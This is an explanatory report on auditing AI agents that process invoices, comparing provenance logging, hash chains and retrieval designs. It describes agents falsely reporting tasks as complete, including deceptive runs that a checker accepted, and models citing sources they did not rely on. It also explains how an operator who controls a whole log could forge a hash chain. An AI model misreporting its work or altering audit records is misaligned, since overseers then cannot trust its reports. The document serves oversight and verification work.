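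Study 2 concerned claims that work was finished. The model correctly planned the six tasks needed to take on a new supplier and reviewed its plan. One task was then reported complete without the required evidence for a data-processing agreement. In all three runs, the comparison system accepted the claim and closed the case, while MATRIX kept the task open. In all three runs of a second version, MATRIX named the missing evidence, kept the failed attempt in its log, checked a countersigned copy and then closed the case.

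Salas designed the comparison system to accept the model's own claims, which almost guaranteed the result. The result shows what an independent check adds, but not how often agents falsely report that they have finished. In a later test of a separate code path, a revised answer from the model skipped the final check, and the system marked two of three deceptive runs complete. Salas has since changed the code to recompute the verdict from the evidence every time.

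In Study 3, a new privacy policy arrived after the agent had completed the six tasks but before the case closed. It changed only the evidence needed for the data-processing agreement. MATRIX followed the recorded dependencies and reissued one task in each of three runs. The comparison system had no such links, so it repeated all six to be safe. Both systems ended up to date, but across the three runs MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18.

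The saving was sixfold because the example was designed so that only one of its six tasks depended on the changed rule. If all six had depended on it, there would have been no saving. Salas also supplied the links and notice of the change, so the study didn't test whether MATRIX could find either. Even so, repeating only the affected task means that nobody has to collect the evidence for the other five again, because it remains valid.

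Study 5 combined these functions in one case whose history, at an estimated 6,160 tokens, exceeded the model's 4,096-token limit. MATRIX passed all 60 behaviour checks over three runs. The comparison system failed the strict test each time because it never obtained independent evidence for one of its completion claims. Phi-4 correctly identified the current state of the case in all three runs, whether it was given fresh facts, MATRIX's records or its own summary of the history. The records made the work easier to check but did not make this answer more accurate.

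All of this is evidence that the mechanism works on cases its author, Salas, designed. The 15 runs in Study 1 are five scenarios repeated three times each, which tests the stability of the model's output, not its performance on new cases. The 60 checks show that the code behaved as specified, but the same project's completeness rule blocked every acceptable packet when the documents came from elsewhere. Salas also assembled the three-part definition after seeing the results.

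### When draft version 8 comes into force

On 1 October, the invented company adopts version 8, which changes only the permitted overrun, from 5% to 3%. Each of the six invoices below belongs to a separate order for €45,000, so the limit for each falls from €47,250 to €46,350. The company applies the limit in force on the day it pays.

| Invoice | Position on 1 October | Reopen? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
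| A, €47,000 | paid in September under version 7 | no | stands |
| B, €47,000 | cleared under version 7, unpaid | yes | hold |
| C, €46,000 | cleared under version 7, unpaid | yes | still clear |
| D, €48,000 | on hold under version 7 | yes | still on hold, with a new ceiling |
| E, €47,000 | on hold because the agent used the draft | yes, as an error | a person decides |
| F, €48,000 | paid in September under version 6 | yes, as an error | recover the excess or approve it |

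Invoices A and B are for the same amount and passed the same test, but only B is still open when the rule changes. Salas defines the affected set as "current" decisions whose dependency paths reach the replaced version. A's path also reaches version 7, so the company has to define when a decision stops being current. For payments, the natural point is when the money leaves the account. This question did not arise in Study 3 because the policy changed before the case closed.

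Invoice F was already a mistake before version 8 existed. A program can find the mistake by comparing when the agent used version 6 with when that version stopped applying. Wang and colleagues list this kind of check as the only one of their proposed provenance measures that needs no outside source of truth, because both times are already in the graph.

Invoice E is harder because the hold was wrong in September, when version 7 permitted the payment, but looks right in October under the new rule. If the agent had followed version 7, the supplier would probably have been paid before the rule changed. Software can't decide whether the company should now make an exception.

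The record must at least keep the error visible. Under PROV, one object can count as several entities. In W3C's example, a car can become a new entity once someone drives it to another city. The draft and the adopted policy should likewise be separate entities, even if their wording is identical. If the graph contains a single entity called "version 8", a reviewer in December could wrongly conclude that E's hold was based on a policy in force.

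The company also has to choose how precise its links should be. If each decision links to version 7 as a whole, the change will reopen every unpaid invoice, including those that match their orders exactly and are waiting only for a second signature. This is fine for the overrun, because repeating a subtraction takes almost no effort. But if people had to judge again whether each consultant's fee was reasonable, it would take a lot of work, so it is worth linking each of those decisions to the clause it depends on.

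### What a hash chain can detect

These links don't help if someone can later change them unnoticed. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system in which each log entry's hash covers the entry's content, its position in the log and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy version, the fingerprint starts at zero. For each entry, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Employee 12 requested the order, so the approval in the second entry breaks the company's rule.

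| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 12 to 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. agent read policy version 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2. employee 12 approved the payment | 12 | 229 | 275 |
| 3. company paid €47,000 | 47,000 | 261 | 690 |

If someone replaces employee 12 with employee 58 and changes nothing else, the second entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 229. Correcting that to 275 breaks the third entry, whose fingerprint of 261 depends on 229. The forger has to recalculate every later entry as well. (Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint. In the toy version, employee 1009 would produce the same result as employee 12.)

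Anyone who controls the whole log can do that recalculation. The forged chain is then consistent and ends in 690 instead of 261, so only someone who kept the number 261 elsewhere can detect the change. Deleting the third entry also leaves a valid chain of two, and the deletion can't be detected unless someone outside holds a later fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that an append-only log within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

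The remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint with someone else at regular intervals. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They argue that this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. The accounts payable office could also email the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening. Entries made since the last deposit could still be altered without detection.

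On synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. The mathematics predicts this result, so the test mainly confirms that they built the system correctly. They state that the system doesn't aim for completeness and can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are true.

Both limits apply to the three entries above. If the approval screen had recorded employee 58 when employee 12 clicked, the chain would have ended in 690 from the start and would pass verification. A reviewer could detect the false approver only with other evidence, such as the login records. A payment that the agent never logged would also leave the chain intact, so the reviewer needs the bank statement to find it.

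### Volume, missing links and declared dependencies

Provenance links themselves take up little storage and computing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an extra 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event. At six events per invoice, a company that handles 10,000 invoices a month would add about 31 megabytes and three seconds of computing time each month.

The documents take up far more space. If each of those 10,000 prompts includes a 100-kilobyte policy, storing every prompt in full takes a gigabyte a month for the policy alone. The company can instead store each version once and log its fingerprint, as long as it never loses the stored copy, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint.

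Structured records can save reviewers' time, which is the scarcer resource. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, when an investigator looked up which safety rules had fired, queries over typed fields returned only relevant events, while only about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. The workloads were again synthetic, but the problem is familiar to anyone who has searched a log for a common word such as "approved".

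A more serious objection is that some links will be missing. Suppose the agent saves a note to its memory that the ceiling for a certain order is €47,250, and next month it uses the note without opening the policy. Unless the note links to version 7 of the policy, a search for decisions that depend on version 7 will miss the decision based on the note, and the old ceiling will remain in use after the change to version 8. Salas warns that missing links leave outdated work uncorrected in this way. A result may therefore depend on a source even when no link between them has been recorded.

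A link can also fail because two systems share no common identifier. Yue Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which an agent sends emails. The agent's log entry for one email names no authorisation and lacks the identifier that would match it to other logs, and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour, so no one can tell from the record whether anyone approved the email. In accounts payable, the safeguard is to put one case number on the invoice, the approval and the payment order from the start.

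A missing link is worse than an unnecessary one, because it can leave a wrong payment undetected, while an unnecessary link causes only one needless recheck. When a policy changes, the company should therefore recheck every open decision in which the agent used it, even though many of those decisions won't have depended on it. The software can log what the agent used, and if the company doubts that the log is complete, it can recheck every open invoice, as the comparison system in Study 3 did.

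This approach also reduces the company's reliance on what the agent declares. Wang and colleagues rate declared links as the weakest kind, because a model may cite a passage it did not use, or may act on a stored note without mentioning it. Software can catch some false declarations by comparing them with the log. If the agent cites version 7 but the software supplied only the draft, the agent can't have read version 7 in that run. If the software supplied both, the log doesn't show whether the agent used version 7, and the company needs either the computed ceiling or a rerun with altered limits.

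A declared link is still worth keeping if the record labels it as declared. Without the label, a reviewer could mistake the agent's claim that it followed version 7 for something the software observed.

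## Comparison with document retrieval and graph-based retrieval

A company can log only what its software exposes, and that depends on how the agent looks things up. The agent can search documents for passages (plain RAG), search them and check the citations, search a graph that a model extracted from the documents (GraphRAG), or query a graph built from the company's own records. Suppose that on 15 September an agent must decide whether to release the €48,000 invoice. Version 7 of the purchasing policy has been in force since 1 January, and version 8 is still a draft.

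### Plain retrieval and the three policy versions

In plain RAG, software splits the company's documents into short passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the agent searches for how much an invoice may exceed its order, the software embeds the query and selects the few passages with the closest embeddings. The software can log the query, the passages and their scores. A reviewer can rerun the search if the company kept the index and the embedding model, but the language model may produce a different answer from the same passages.

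Similarity has nothing to do with whether a policy is in force. Suppose all three versions contain the sentence "An invoice may exceed its order by at most 5%", except that the figure is 10% in version 6 and 3% in version 8. A simple measure of similarity divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two lengths. The question "How far may an invoice exceed its order?" has eight words, six of which also appear in the ten-word policy sentence:

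6 / √(8 × 10) ≈ 0.67

All three versions get the same score, because the percentage is the only difference between them and the question doesn't contain one. Embeddings would give slightly different scores, but the differences would be unrelated to each version's status. The search may therefore return all three versions or any one of them.

*VersionRAG* (2025) calls this "version conflation". In its example, a developer asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js. Ordinary retrieval returns passages from three versions, with conflicting information about the function's status.

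To select version 7, the software needs data that the passage may not contain: which policy it belongs to, whether the company adopted it, its first and last days in force, and which purchases it covers. A filter can then discard every version that was not in force on 15 September. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes ConflictRAG, a system that ranks conflicting sources partly by recency, which could favour the draft.

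It also helps to record when someone entered each date. If the company adopts version 8 on 1 October but a clerk registers it on the 5th, an agent working on the 3rd will use version 7. A reviewer who sees only the adoption date would blame the agent for the delay in registering version 8.

The software has to apply the filter at retrieval time. As *Revoked but Still Authoritative* points out, a revoked policy is still the organisation's genuine document, so it will pass checks on its source.

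Similarity search can also miss the document that announces a change. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a release note that reported the repair of a security flaw. The note mentioned a "release" and a version number but shared few words with a question about the flaw. It ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents, so the system answered that the flaw was still unpatched. A board minute that "adopts the revised terms" could be just as hard to find with a question about invoices. An explicit link from the old policy to its replacement solves this, but someone has to create it. A company that adds such links and dates to its RAG system has begun to build a curated record of its policies.

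### Whether the cited source supports the answer

In the second design, the agent cites a passage for each claim, and a checker compares the claim with the passage. The software selects passages as before. The log also contains each claim, its cited passage and the checker's verdict, so a reviewer can repeat the comparison without rerunning the agent. If the agent writes "the limit is 5%" and cites version 7, the check passes. The check would also pass if the agent wrote "the limit is 10%" and cited version 6, because that is the limit stated in version 6.

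In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested citations in web research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the cited links worked, and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reviewer who skimmed a few of the linked pages would greatly overestimate how often the citations support the claims.

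The share of claims that were supported also fell as the agents searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An invoice check needs only a few lookups, so the figures near 80% are probably more relevant to it.

Part of the shortfall may come from the grading. A language model judged support and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which a human writer might not have intended. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks, one where accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% and one where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Because results vary between tests, a company should measure support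 on its own documents.

When several agents work together, citations can get lost between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in three open-source research systems by comparing each agent's output with its own input. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences, compared with 62% for a component that summarised several documents together. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors, mostly faulty or missing citations rather than invented facts.

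The study covered only 20 research tasks, and the automatic verdicts matched human ones for 76% of 50 sampled sentences. Its remedy is easy to apply, however. Hirsch and colleagues told the final agent not to use uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of properly supported claims by about five points. In accounts payable, the agent that decides on the payment should likewise receive the policy clause and its version number rather than another agent's summary of "the purchasing policy".

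### Whether the model relied on the source it cited

A source can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. If the agent answers from its training and then finds a passage that supports the answer, the citation can be correct but unfaithful.

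They tested this by planting words from the model's answer in documents that it had no good reason to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words of a sentence to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
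3. The model answers again, and a program checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its prompt.

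With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened for 9.1% to 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of seven points.

The earlier study reported rates of up to 57%. Its 55% figure came from planting words in documents that the model already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan show that such a figure means little, because in their own test the model cited every such document even without the planted words. The 57% figure avoids this flaw because it came from uncited documents, but it was measured on a different model, Command R+, and counts only answers that repeated the original statement.

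Even the lower rates are ambiguous. A model that cites the altered passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words, and Khan and Bhuyan didn't check cases by hand to see how often this happened. The test also can't show that a model relied on the passages it kept citing. A model could find its answer in the draft but cite version 7, and keep citing version 7 no matter how many words the researchers planted elsewhere.

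An auditor needs only the stored claim and passage to check whether the passage supports the claim, but checking whether the agent relied on the passage requires new runs, such as the reruns with altered policy limits described earlier.

### Graphs that a model extracts from documents

Some answers require facts from several documents. To check whether an approver had authority, an agent may need the payment record, a delegation letter and a list of who reports to whom, and no single passage resembles the question. GraphRAG is meant for such "multi-hop" questions. A model reads each passage in advance and extracts facts as triples, such as "Weber – may approve – payments for Plant 2". Software merges different names for the same thing and joins the triples into a graph. Some methods also group related items and have a model summarise each group.

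Software matches a question to items in the graph and follows the links to neighbouring facts or passages. It can log the items it matched, the links it followed and the text it retrieved. A reviewer can repeat the retrieval on a saved copy of the graph. Rebuilding the graph from the documents is less reliable, because the model may extract different triples.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches under the same settings in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. The table shows some of their results. The first two numeric columns are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and the last two are percentages of correct answers.

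| Method | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions | Second multi-hop set | Unanswerable questions in that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Graph used to find passages (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
| Graph neighbourhoods with local summaries | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| High-level summaries only | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |

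Plain RAG did best on single facts, such as the overrun limit, while the better graph methods led by about three points on multi-hop questions. The last column, which matters a lot for an audit, covers questions that the documents didn't answer. The right response was to say so, and the method that read only high-level summaries did this less than a fifth of the time. An agent that behaves this way would make up a rule for a purchase that no policy covers. Plain retrieval has a similar problem. In Salas's test of it, the model cited irrelevant records when no policy applied.

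Other comparisons have found similar results. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that plain RAG retrieved 83.2% of the needed evidence for simple questions about novels, and that graphs helped more as questions became more complex. Graphs also bring in more irrelevant text. In tests reported in *LinearRAG* (2025), plain RAG scored 62.87% for context relevance, while graph methods scored between 36.86% and 54.61%.

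*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent still benefits from a graph when it can search several times. Such an agent might not need one, since it can look up the approver first and then the delegation. With a single search, the best of five graph methods led plain retrieval by 0.5 points on general questions and 27.2 points on multi-hop ones. Repeated searching reduced the multi-hop lead to 21.6 points with one agent design but increased it to 31.6 with another.

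These leads probably overstate the graph methods' advantage. The plain retriever searched a complete 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph methods appear to have indexed only the passages supplied with the test questions, a much easier search. Fan and colleagues also picked the best graph method for each set of questions. They found that larger models narrowed the gap, from 14.7 to 9.8 points in one comparison and from 7.8 to 7.2 in another. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence on whether the best current agents benefit from an extracted graph.

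### Errors in extracted graphs

Estimates of how accurately models extract triples vary with what researchers count. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 extracted triples and found 2.4% faulty. Most of the faulty triples were only loosely related to the evidence, some had no basis in it, and a few distorted its meaning, for example by reversing cause and effect. This error rate is good for a single triple, but if an answer depended on five triples with independent errors, at least one would be faulty about 11% of the time (1 − 0.976⁵).

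A graph can also be accurate but incomplete. Han and colleagues found that only about two-thirds of the entities that were correct answers appeared in their extracted graphs. This probably explains why searching the triples alone did so badly.

Merging names is another source of error. *Less is More* (2025) proves that if software doesn't merge duplicates, GraphRAG reduces to plain RAG, because no links connect facts from different passages. For an approval rule, a missed duplicate can be worse than having no graph. If the same person appears as "Jana Weber" on the order and "J. Weber" on the approval, the graph may contain two people, and a payment that Weber both requested and approved would appear to have been approved by someone else. If two employees who share a name were merged, a payment requested by one and approved by the other would appear to be self-approved.

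Contradictions arise because a model usually processes each passage separately. It might extract three limits for the same kind of invoice from the three policy versions and lose the version numbers. The graph would then be harder to audit than the original documents, where each limit at least appears under a version heading.

*MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports that removing the rarest kinds of triples, 40% of the total, raised accuracy slightly, from 64.85% to 65.28%. This suggests that many extracted triples are noise. Cleaning up a policy graph this way would still be risky, because an exception may appear only once. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) lists other faults, including wrong relation types and several things combined into one. A reviewer can detect these only by returning to the source text, so each triple needs a link to the passage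 and document version it came from.

### Querying a curated business graph

A curated graph takes its facts from maintained systems such as the order ledger, the staff directory and the policy register. The agent, or software acting for it, selects records by identifier, type and date. For the invoice, the query could look like this:

```
MATCH (i:Invoice {id: 'INV-1'})-[:BILLS]->(o:Order),
      (p:PolicyVersion {policy: 'purchasing'})
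WHERE p.adopted AND p.first_day <= $day
  AND (p.last_day IS NULL OR $day <= p.last_day)
RETURN p.version, o.net * (1 + p.limit) AS ceiling, i.net
```

With "$day" set to 15 September, the query returns version 7, a ceiling of €47,250 and an invoice amount of €48,000. Versions 6 and 8 don't meet the query's conditions, no matter how similar their wording is. The log contains the query, the date and the returned rows. A reviewer can run the same query in December and still get version 7, although version 8 will be in force by then.

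The accuracy of the query's results depends on the records. If nobody entered the last day of version 6, the query returns two ceilings, though the conflict is obvious. The graph also omits the phone call in which the supplier explained the extra €3,000, unless someone recorded it.

There is less experimental evidence for this design than for GraphRAG. The 2023 insurance benchmark compared a curated graph with direct SQL, not with document search. Two 2026 studies come closer to comparing the design with RAG, but neither tested whether an outside reviewer could reconstruct a decision.

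### Adding the order of a business process

*Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) studies agents that have to choose the right business services and call them in the right order. Its graph covers 14 standard business processes and 42 enterprise services, the latter mostly from public descriptions of SAP's business software. Software loaded the service descriptions automatically, but Khan and Farea hand-wrote the 45 links that connect process steps to the types of record they use.

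Suppose a user asks the agent to create a purchase order and then confirm delivery. Similarity search finds the purchase-order service. The software then follows the graph from "create purchase order" to the next step, "post goods receipt", and adds the service for that step, even though the request used different words for it.

For 74 requests of this kind, the graph method raised the share of correct record types among the top three results (Recall@3) from 67.5% to 73.2%. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the difference didn't meet the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests and they had written the requests to avoid the words that similarity search relies on. On the other 64 test requests, the graph method did slightly worse, 90.1% against 91.7%. There is stronger evidence that the process links caused the gain, since all of it disappeared when the researchers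 removed them. The method also brought no gain on a separate collection of services with no process descriptions.

Khan and Farea then had an agent carry out 81 multi-step tasks, three times each, on a simulated system. With the graph, the agent completed 38.7% of the runs, compared with 10.3% for a baseline that retrieved text chunks. Much of the gap arose because the baseline made no attempt to read or write a record in 173 of its 243 runs, compared with 78 for the graph agent. On an earlier set of 26 tasks, the baseline did better, 29.5% to 19.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the system isn't ready for deployment.

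Another test used 56 requests that implied a code without naming it, such as one for a "standard" purchase order, whose valid code is NB.

| Information given to the agent | Runs that tried to create a record | Runs among these with an invalid call | Invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| names of services and fields | 127 | 100 (79%) | 60 |
| the same, plus valid codes as plain text | 128 | 59 (46%) | 0 |
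| full specification from the graph | 101 | 3 (3%) | 0 |

A plain list of codes was enough to stop the agent inventing them, so a company doesn't need a graph for that. The full specification prevented most of the remaining errors, but it also listed the required fields and showed how to nest them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same specification written as ordinary text would have worked as well. The simulated system also checked calls against the data used to build the graph, which favoured the graph agent.

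Auditors can also use the process links to check the trace. If the company's process requires a goods receipt before payment, a program can flag any payment in the trace that has no earlier goods receipt. A text search may retrieve the same requirement, but the reviewer then has to interpret it.

### Rules that join many items at once

An ordinary graph link joins two things, but the approval rule involves a payment, its amount, the requester, the approver and a policy version. In a hypergraph, a single link, called a hyperedge, can join all five. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use hyperedges in HEAR, a system they built at the Chinese company SUPCON and describe in *Hypergraph Enterprise Agentic Reasoner over Heterogeneous Business Systems*. HEAR's lower layer describes the company's tables and how they connect, while the data stay in the original systems. The hyperedges above it contain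 business rules, and some also contain step-by-step procedures for recurring questions.

An ordinary graph can do much the same by making the approval a separate item with five links. HEAR represents each hyperedge this way. The main benefit is that an agent retrieves the whole rule, rather than the amount limit without the condition about the requester.

The team tested HEAR on SUPCON's order data with two sets of questions, one with 95 questions about why a particular contract had not been fulfilled and the other with 160 varied questions. All the methods below received the same business rules.

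| Method | Contract questions correct | Varied questions fully correct | Varied questions at least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAR with a written procedure | 94.7% | 37.1% | 88.7% |
| HEAR without it | 74.2% | 35.8% | 86.2% |
| Search over table descriptions | 52.6% | 29.6% | 85.5% |
| Plain list of tables | 51.5% | 28.9% | 88.7% |

The experts had written the procedure for exactly the question in the first set, so the 20-point gain shows the value of writing down how to answer a recurring question. Checking invoices also involves recurring questions. On varied questions, the advantage was much smaller, and a plain list of tables did equally well if partly correct answers counted. An auditor should not count partly correct answers, because a correct amount with the wrong policy version can still lead to an improper payment.

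The company hasn't released the data or the code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. HEAR's rules are also written in ordinary language for the model to interpret, so they guide the agent but don't guarantee that it complies.

### What each design records, and why to combine them

The table assumes that the company logs each design properly but adds no other controls.

| | Plain RAG | RAG with checked citations | GraphRAG | Curated business graph |
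|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | question, passages, answer | also each claim, its source and the verdict | question, links followed, passages, answer | exact query, date and rows returned |
| In what context | searches only | searches and failed citation checks | searches only | also approvals and status changes that the source systems record |
| Did it comply | a person must read the passages and find the version in force | shows support, but not whether the source governs | as for plain RAG, with possible extraction errors | a program can check structured rules if the facts and limits have dates |
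| Who was responsible | names only where the text contains them | same | names may be duplicated or wrongly merged | identified requester and approver |
| Is the evidence trustworthy | depends on how the company protects the log | same | same | same |
| Building cost | low | low, plus a check for each claim | a model must process every document, and again after changes | people must define, link and maintain the records |
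| Coverage of unstructured text | everything in the index | everything in the index | partial if the agent sees only triples | only what someone has entered |

The curated graph is strongest on compliance and responsibility but weakest on coverage, which is a good reason to combine it with document search. Han and colleagues tested two ways of combining plain RAG with GraphRAG. One sent each question to the method that suited it, and the other gave the model evidence from both. Both improved results across their benchmarks. Their graphs were built from text, so the study doesn't directly test a combination with a curated graph. The argument for combining is stronger with a curated graph, though, because the graph and the documents contain different information.

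For the invoice, a query would fetch the amounts, the people and the policy in force, and code would apply the 5% limit and hold the payment. The agent would then search only the documents linked to this order. It might find an email in which the requester agreed to pay €3,000 for a rush delivery, and cite it in a note to the clerk. The clerk could ask someone with authority to amend the order, or send the invoice back. If the agent cited the wrong email, the clerk would waste some time, but the payment would stay on hold because the hold didn't depend on the search.

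Some decisions depend on text, such as a price formula in a contract. A model can extract the formula and propose it as a new record with a link to the clause. A person can then confirm the record before any payment uses it. This limits the manual work to the facts that determine payments, while the rest of the contract stays searchable.

Combining register queries with document search adds ways to fail. The register may list a limit of 5% while an outdated document lists 10%, so the company has to decide in advance which one to follow. If software chooses between querying and searching, the log must include that choice, or a reviewer may not notice that the agent took a limit from a passage when it should have queried the register.

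The effort depends on how much the company tries to cover. Linking a process step to its records took a median of about 20 minutes in Khan and Farea's timing test, and HEAR's procedure took one to two days. Either would be easy to justify for 10,000 invoices a month. A company with a few dozen invoices a year could reasonably settle for a folder of dated policies and a person who looks up the one that applies.
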